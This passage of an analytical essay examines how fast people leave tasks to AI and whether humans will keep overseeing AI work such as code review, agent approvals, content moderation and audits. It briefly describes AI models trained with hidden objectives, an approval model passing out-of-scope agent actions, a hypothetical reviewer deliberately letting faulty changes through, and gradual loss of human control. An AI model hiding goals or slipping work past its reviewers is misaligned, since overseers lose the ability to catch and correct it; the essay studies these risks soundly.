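Later studies with more technologies got similar averages. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) estimated 42 years for 25 technologies, and Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, estimated 41 years for 31. Some of the 31 are:

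| Technology | Invented | Average years until countries adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

These figures are better evidence of acceleration than the eleven tasks, but they probably exaggerate it. The data on 4G end in 2023, so no country could have a lag of more than 14 years. The only technologies in the study from after 1990 are three generations of mobile network, and each could use the previous one's masts and customers. Solar power and electric cars, which need a lot of new equipment, took about as long as nineteenth-century inventions. Fink and colleagues' summary gives an average lag of 15 years for technologies since 2000, but the only two in their results had lags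 of 7 and 2 years.

A country's adoption lag ends when the country starts using a technology. People may keep working long after that, so the lag doesn't measure how long they keep a task. The telephone's 51-year lag ended at about the time countries began hiring operators.

### Will AI spread faster?

The Carnegie Endowment sorts people in the debate about AI and jobs partly by when they expect AI to complete many work tasks reliably. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, are among those who expect it within five to ten years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the economist Daron Acemoglu expect it to take longer. But someone could expect very capable AI by 2030 and still think people will keep most of their tasks for decades afterwards.

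Narayanan and Kapoor argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that adoption will stay slow where errors have serious consequences, because developers can't foresee everything that will go wrong in use. They had earlier listed about 50 kinds of system that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

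Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is a program from the health records company Epic that was supposed to warn of sepsis. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and sent doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. They also contrast AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with driverless cars, which needed more than two decades because a car can't learn from millions of crashes.

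The medical tasks fit the argument that serious errors delay adoption, but share trading doesn't, since other firms kept their algorithms after Knight Capital's disaster. Such errors seem to delay adoption mostly when they harm someone other than the firm saving the wages, such as a patient, and a regulator or court can act for that person. A trading firm bears its own losses and can decide that the savings are worth them.

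Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI is spreading unusually fast even outside such work. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 40% of American adults used generative AI, whereas personal computers had reached 20% after three years. But a chatbot costs far less to try than a computer did, and most people used generative AI so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI may have spread more slowly than the PC when measured by hours of use. However, these figures are from the start of adoption, before AI agents could finish long pieces of office work.

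In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander draws the opposite conclusion from the comparison with the PC. He defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between an AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He puts a 25% chance on a gap of under three years and a 50% chance on under ten. He estimates that PCs took about 20 years to go from invaluable for most jobs to in use at most jobs. He halves that figure for AI because AI companies' revenue has grown faster than PC companies' did at the same stage.

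A 50% chance within ten years is equivalent to about a 7% chance each year, more than four times the rate for the eleven tasks. The gap between the two estimates is smaller than it looks because Alexander starts counting later, when AI can already do nearly the whole job, and stops earlier, when AI does half the jobs rather than almost all of them.

Alexander expects a short gap mainly because AI can help to install itself. A company that bought computers needed technicians, security staff and special software, whereas a capable AI could do that work and also plan the staff's training. This argument is strong where reorganisation caused the delay, as in the early years of the telephone switch, but much weaker where a law requires a doctor. Alexander accepts this, and regulation accounts for almost all of the probability he gives to a gap longer than ten years. He adds that regulators have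 delayed Waymo's driverless taxis by only about five years.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) forecasts tasks and jobs separately. A researcher tried to hand over three tasks to AI, including writing an article and publishing it online. The researcher gave AI even odds of managing each one by a date between late 2027 and early 2029, depending on the task, but expected the job to last "a handful more years" by moving on to whatever AI still did badly. This is one person's guess, but it accounts for the shift to other tasks, which many forecasts ignore.

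*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* looks more rigorous but is less informative. It projects that 93.2% of 236 occupations in fields such as finance, law and healthcare will face at least a moderate risk of displacement in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2030. The projection can't be evidence of how quickly firms adopt AI, because it assumes a curve for that adoption, with growth in the Bay Area fastest in early 2024.

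All these forecasts call for caution. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, argues that AI's abilities have been easier to predict than its effects on society. Its example is a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo about the years to 2026, which predicted the technology much better than its social effects.

### Leaving through the hiring office

The number of people doing a task can fall without layoffs if employers stop replacing those who leave. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, argue that AI mostly affects employment this way, because layoffs cost money and lose employees' knowledge of the business, while ordinary turnover reduces staff within a few years. They cite an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that employment of software engineers has kept growing since ChatGPT, but about 3 percentage points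 a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Over three years, that leaves roughly 9% fewer engineers than there would have been. The estimate omits people who went to work for themselves, so the true shortfall may be smaller.

Few layoffs have a documented link to AI. In March 2025 New York State added a box to its layoff notices for companies to tick if AI was involved. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026 one company, the coffee maker Nespresso, had ticked it, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off in the state. Some companies may have left the box blank even though AI was involved, but others blame AI when it had little to do with their decision. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than a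 shortage of money.

The lag can also be negative, when people leave a task before a machine does it better. Some employers cut staff before the machine is ready. In another survey, of over 1,000 executives worldwide, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had made them because of AI they had introduced.

Narayanan and Kapoor's title goes further than this evidence supports. AI agents led developers to write eight times as many lines of code but release only 30% more software, which suggests that deciding what to build and checking the result were holding them back. But the gap doesn't show that better AI could never speed up those tasks.

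A fall in hiring is hard to see in official statistics. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, expects companies to freeze hiring before they lay off workers or cut pay, but expects the freezes to be the hardest to detect, since no one reports a job that a company never created. Chen's argument is theoretical, but lost openings also mattered when cities switched to dial telephones. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* treats the young women who might have become operators as a larger group at risk than the existing operators.

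Using the broadest payroll data, Esposito and Zhang (2026) found in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* that American industries more exposed to language models had gained or lost jobs at the same rate as others up to early 2026. In their model, a sudden jump in AI's efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6%, but the same improvement spread over seven years cuts them by only about a quarter of a percent. They acknowledge that the data fit slow adoption and no effect equally well. A slowdown confined to one occupation, such as software engineering, could easily go unnoticed in figures for whole industries.

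If employers stop hiring people for a task, the number doing it falls only as fast as they leave. If a tenth leave each year, half will be gone in under seven years. In a profession that people seldom quit before retirement, perhaps 3% leave each year, and losing half takes about 23 years. Young people hoping to enter that profession would be shut out from the first year.

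## Whether people will keep the work of overseeing AI

When employers stop hiring people for a task, they may still need people to supervise the machines that do it. People in oversight roles review, approve, monitor or audit what other people or machines produce. This section covers five such roles: reviewing AI-written code, approving the actions of AI agents, moderating what people post online, assessing the risks of new products, and auditing the companies that develop AI. AI already does part of the work in all five.

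### Code and agents' actions

Software companies usually want a second developer to read a change before it goes into a product. This review gets harder as agents write more of the code. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes a shift in which people define goals, evaluate results and step in when necessary, while AI does the work in between.

AI has taken over some of the evaluating too. GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, announced in March 2026 that its AI performed more than one in five of the code reviews there. The same month Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a reviewing tool it had been using on its own code. Its engineers' output had tripled in a year. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% with the tool, though a person still had to approve each change. These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the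 tool, and they don't show how many bugs it missed.

*Harness engineering* (2026) describes an OpenAI team that handed almost all of its code review to agents. Agents also wrote the team's entire product, about a million lines of code. People could review the changes but didn't have to. Starting from an empty project made this much easier.

Coding agents also ask permission before they run a command or edit a file. Anthropic found that users approved 93% of these requests, and in 2026 it offered a mode in which a second AI model decides instead. In Anthropic's tests, that model wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and let through 17% of a small set of actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. We don't have the same figures for people, so we can't tell whether they or the model oversee agents better.

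People ask to approve fewer of an AI agent's actions as they gain experience with it. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had partly replaced approving its actions with monitoring them.

### Content moderation at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has long used both software and human moderators, many of them employed by contractors. In 2025 it said that language models were starting to do better than people in "select policy areas" (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*). In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Meta would cut back on contractors (*Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*).

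Four people told the Financial Times that by June 2026 language models had taken over about half of the requests at Meta that would have gone to human reviewers. In their account, relayed by the Chinese news site Phoenix (2026), human review might fall by more than 90% for some kinds of content. The title of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) makes a much larger claim. Meta intends to keep people for the hardest decisions. Its examples, quoted in San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI*, are appeals against closed accounts and reports to the police.

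Meta told the Guardian in November that its newest systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Employees told the same newspaper that the systems misjudge nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that some teams have shrunk by half. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports both accounts. Both can be true because the average over all posts can improve while decisions about satire in a less common language get worse. Meta's figures also come from its own tests, using rules it wrote and its own definition of a mistake.

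If Meta's figures are right, moderators began to lose the work within about a year of the machines first outperforming them. No law required Meta to employ them, and Phoenix reports that the change could save the company billions of dollars a year. People outside the company are still trying to influence how the machines moderate. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, announced research on principles for the whole industry.

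### Risk reviews at Meta

Until recently, people also did almost all of Meta's reviews of new features. They asked whether a feature could invade users' privacy, harm children or spread falsehoods, and it could not launch until they approved it. Allyn and Bond obtained internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" that listed the risks and what to do about them. The team itself would then confirm that it had done those things. People would review a project if it raised new risks or the team asked for their help.

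Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would audit them. But the documents showed it was also considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. He added that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises. Allyn and Bond report that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Meta was therefore moving some decisions to a machine and others to product teams that had a reason to approve.

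In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in privacy and risk management. The executive Michel Protti told staff in a memo that "we don't need as many roles", according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Meta's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) argues for the change on the grounds that the company carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and that experts used to spend hours collecting information and filling in forms before a review could start. AI can plainly save that time, but it is unclear whether it spots as many risks as the reviewers did.

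### Auditing AI developers

People still lead the auditing of AI companies, though AI does a growing share of the testing. In an experiment Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, and three did. That July, Anthropic reported that an AI agent found the same objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when it pooled the findings of many attempts. In October, Anthropic released a free tool in which one model holds test conversations with another and a third model grades the conversations.

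AI can run far more tests than people can, but the human teams were better at the puzzle, at least in 2025. An audit of a company also involves interviewing staff, checking records and judging whether managers are hiding something. Nobody seems to have compared people with AI on these tasks.

### Two forecasts of supervision

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to involve controlling AI. They compare this to factories, where people who once made things by hand now monitor assembly lines, program robots and check quality. They expect control to come from audits, live monitoring, limits on what an AI can access, and circuit breakers like those in securities trading, rather than from a person approving every action. Requiring that approval would waste most of the benefit of automation, so the person would end up approving actions without checking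 them or the company would lose to a less careful rival. People would also spend more time specifying what they want, which is already hard when outsourcing software projects.

Their main reason is that AI nobody controls properly will make too many mistakes to be commercially worthwhile. They cite driverless cars, where the cautious Waymo became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

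Meta's plan for its own workforce gives them a newer example. In January 2026 its leaders planned to have AI agents do much of the company's daily work under small groups of people, and considered cutting some teams by up to 60%. Meta laid off 10% of its employees in May but called off the second round, as Reuters reported in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). Employees were in revolt, and the agents were not delivering the expected gains. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) gives figures from the Reuters investigation:

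| Measure at Meta | Increase |
|---|---|
| Changes to internal code | 220% |
| New or updated features that reached users | 36% |
| Major technical incidents and possible data leaks | 40% |
| Staff time spent fixing them | 70% |

If these figures cover the same period, incidents per code change fell by more than half, but incidents per feature rose slightly. The company was producing far more code for each improvement users saw, and paying its own staff to fix the problems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect costs like this to keep companies careful.

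In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to weaken human oversight of AI, without any AI having to seize power. A firm lets AI make some decisions about investment or suppliers because AI makes them faster and better. Its rivals do the same, and a firm that insists on strict human oversight falls behind. Each step makes sense to the people who take it. AI can also be copied cheaply and work without rest, so its output soon becomes too large, fast and complex for people to follow. And once people expect a machine to take over a skill, they stop spending years learning it, so fewer people are able to check the machine's work.

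A government could require firms to keep people in charge. But Kulveit and colleagues think firms that profit from AI will use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to citizens whose work it no longer needs. This is a serious problem for relying on law to preserve oversight, because the law could change. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

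The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. In both, people stop checking every action, but one forecast is about the number of jobs and the other is about how much influence people have. Suppose a company's agents take 100 times as many actions as before, and people spend 2% as long on each, on average. The company needs twice as many overseers, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, even though each action gets much less attention.

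They do disagree about who bears the consequences of poor oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that markets failed to make social media companies careful, because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product. Meta's risk reviews are an example. Meta loses money the same day a bad code change takes down Facebook, but researchers may argue for years over whether a feature harmed teenagers. So it is not surprising that Meta pulled back from replacing engineers but went ahead with replacing risk reviewers.

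The forecasts also depend on how good AI becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who use AI, except in a few activities such as chess. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, expects many more activities to become like chess. In Planned Obsolescence, she defines "supremacy" as the stage at which removing people from a whole sector would raise its productivity. Her rough guess is that AI research will reach that stage within about five years.

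Productivity is a poor measure of oversight, however. Someone who stops a profitable but dangerous project lowers productivity by doing the job well.

### The six explanations applied to code review

Code reviewers read a change to a program and decide whether it is fit to use. Their role is a good one for testing the explanations for past lags, because companies record who approved each change and AI already does some of the work.

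The view that a job is more than its main task is partly right. When Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied code reviews at Microsoft in 2013, only about one comment in seven concerned a defect. Reviews also taught colleagues how the code worked and led to better designs. These benefits may keep developers employed after AI gets better at finding bugs, but they are a weak reason for developers to read every change, particularly when agents write and maintain the code.

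Law and payment give people little reason to keep reviewing code. Nobody needs a licence to do it, and no insurer pays a fee for it. The exceptions are areas such as aircraft software, where safety standards call for independent checks. As with legal documents, the need for someone to blame is a better reason to keep a person's name on the approval than to have that person read the code. Cigna's doctors reportedly signed insurance denials in about a second each, and a developer can approve 2,000 lines of code just as quickly.

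In a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. But 84% used the tools or planned to, and Anthropic's users gave AI agents more freedom as they gained experience. Distrust might keep developers overseeing AI a few years longer, but probably not decades longer, especially as managers can overrule them.

Reorganisation matters more. An AI reviewer fits easily into the existing procedure because it leaves comments on the same page as a human one. Removing the human reviewer takes more preparation, including automatic tests and a way to release a change to a few users and quickly undo it. A new company can build these from the start, but a bank with 40-year-old programs and few tests may need many years to add them.

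Competition is the strongest influence on whether people keep overseeing AI. A software company that stops using human reviewers saves their wages and can release products sooner than rivals that wait for review. It finds out within hours if a change makes its product crash, but a security hole may stay hidden for years, so competition will reward companies much more for avoiding visible mistakes than for avoiding hidden ones.

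### How many years?

The exit rates from the eleven earlier tasks give a rough range for code review:

| Basis for the rate | Exit rate per year | Chance that people still do it after ten years | Years until the odds of exit are even |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven tasks, from first win | 1.6% | 85% | 43 |
| The eight tasks outside medicine | 2.5% | 78% | 28 |
| All eleven plus ten invented tasks that ended after five years | 4.1% | 66% | 17 |

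Counting from 2026, people would have a 50% chance of having left code review by some date between 2043 and 2069. That range understates the uncertainty. If their chance of leaving is 2.5% a year, they have a 10% chance of leaving within about four years and a 10% chance of staying for more than 90.

The start date is also doubtful. Anthropic's tool prompted more comments than people had been making, but that isn't a controlled comparison with qualified reviewers who had time to do the job properly. If AI hasn't yet beaten people at review, the period to be measured hasn't begun. However, OpenAI's team largely stopped reviewing without waiting for such a comparison.

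The explanations suggest that people will keep code review for a time near the short end of the range. In most companies no law protects the human reviewer's role, the machine is easy to install, and competition is strong. Even 17 years seems long for routine changes to a product that can fail harmlessly, though 43 years may be too short for software that flies aircraft.

### Why oversight differs from earlier tasks

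People often can't check whether an oversight decision was right. A chess game has a winner, and a later scan or biopsy can show whether a radiologist missed a tumour. But if a risk reviewer blocks a feature, nobody learns what harm it would have done, and if the reviewer approves it and nothing happens, the decision may have been right or just lucky.

Rare disasters make a field win especially hard to establish. If a reviewer misses nothing in a test, the number of test cases needed to be 95% sure that its true miss rate is below *p* is about

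cases needed = 3 / *p*

To show that an AI misses fewer than one dangerous change in 1,000, a company would have to test it on 3,000 changes known to be dangerous, and the AI would have to catch them all. If only one real change in 10,000 is dangerous, the company would need about 30 million changes to collect that many. It could plant dangerous changes instead, but the result would hold only if they resembled the real ones. Human reviewers are hard to test for the same reason, and nobody has tested them this way either.

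An overseer must also be trustworthy, which is different from being accurate on average. Suppose a coding agent makes 100 serious mistakes. A reviewer that catches 90% of them, whatever their type, leaves 10. Suppose another reviewer is a similar model, trained on similar data, and can't recognise 50 of the mistakes because it would have made them too. If it catches 90% of the rest, 55 get through. The two reviewers might look equally good on ordinary tests. An AI that deliberately let certain changes through would be even harder to detect.

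People aren't automatically more trustworthy than machines. A product manager who wants to launch on Friday, for example, is a poor judge of whether to wait. But a company can question a human reviewer and a court can punish one. This gives people a reason to be careful, and there is no clear equivalent for a machine.

A growing workload can also end human review before anyone decides to end it. The number of code changes at Meta rose by 220%. With the same reviewers working the same hours, each change would get 31% of the time it had before, and about 10% after another rise of that size. The rule that a person must approve every change could stay in force throughout. Radiologists also faced a growing number of scans, but hospitals paid for more radiologists because each reading earned a fee. Code reviews earn no fee, so a company has less reason to hire more reviewers as the amount of code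 grows.

### Rules that require a person

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. Makers must design each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. If a system identifies people from a distance by their faces, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

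The article was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Apart from the rule on identifying people, it doesn't require anyone to review every decision. A company could comply by having one well-trained person oversee a system that makes thousands of decisions an hour. The article doesn't cover ordinary code review.

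An older EU rule on personal data limits decisions that a machine makes alone if they seriously affect someone. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision when lenders rely on it heavily. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee pass on the score. This is one of the few laws that apply even when a person's role in the decision is nominal.

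In the United States, the main new commitment is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). That should create some oversight jobs. But requiring companies to hire auditors does more to ensure that audits happen than that people carry them out, since an auditing firm can hand much of its work to AI.

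Meta has been under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, since 2012. Current and former employees told Allyn and Bond that this was why it had to review products for privacy. Meta still had to carry out these reviews when it began to automate them. Its plan left decisions about products and data in the EU with its Irish headquarters, so stricter European rules may have kept more people reviewing products there.

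### Does required oversight work?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. People follow bad recommendations and override good ones. He also argued that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms seem safe and letting agencies blame their staff when the algorithms fail.

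An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, published in 2025, supports Green's conclusion. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made decisions about hiring or lending with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so having a person make the final decision did not remove the discrimination.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that a more sophisticated automatic system makes the human role harder, because the machine handles the easy cases and leaves people the difficult ones with little practice (summarised in Hendrick, 2026, *AI Automates Scut Work But Requires Increased Human Supervision*). She added that people can't watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) raises a similar concern, that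 workers who monitor many AI alerts on factory equipment can become too trusting as the work becomes routine.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. The safety driver had spent about a third of the trip looking at a phone. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, much as Green would have predicted.

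None of this shows that all oversight fails. Green's evidence comes mainly from people judging individual recommendations, so it is less informative about audits or automatic limits. People can also improve results when they know something the machine doesn't, as they have in mixed teams where the person was the better partner. Before agencies use an algorithm, Green wants them to prove that it suits the purpose and that the planned human oversight works. That is a sensible test for companies too. A human check that fails this test costs money and gives false reassurance, but removing it without a better replacement would leave the machine with no check.

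### Signs that people are leaving

Job titles will be a late sign that people have stopped overseeing AI, since people keep their titles after their roles become nominal. The time between a reviewer opening a change and approving it would be more informative. Nobody can read 1,000 lines of code in 20 seconds, and many companies already have the records to show how often reviewers approve changes that quickly.

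A company could test whether its reviewers still catch errors by planting faulty changes among the real ones, as airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into their X-rays. If reviewers asked for fewer corrections but caught as many planted errors as before, the agents' code would probably have improved. If they also caught fewer planted errors, their role would be turning into a formality.

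Another sign is that human review stops being the default. Meta's risk reviewers used to see every project, but under the new plan they would see most projects only if the product team asked. Human approval also stops being the default when a user turns off an AI agent's requests for permission. A company might also stop measuring how well its human overseers perform, much as the WMT translation contest has largely stopped commissioning human translations. It then couldn't tell whether the overseers still added anything.

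A drop in junior hiring may be the earliest sign that people will stop overseeing AI. Most people learn to review code by writing it, so a company that stops recruiting junior developers today will have fewer experienced reviewers in ten years. It may then hand the reviewing to AI because it can't find people to do it.
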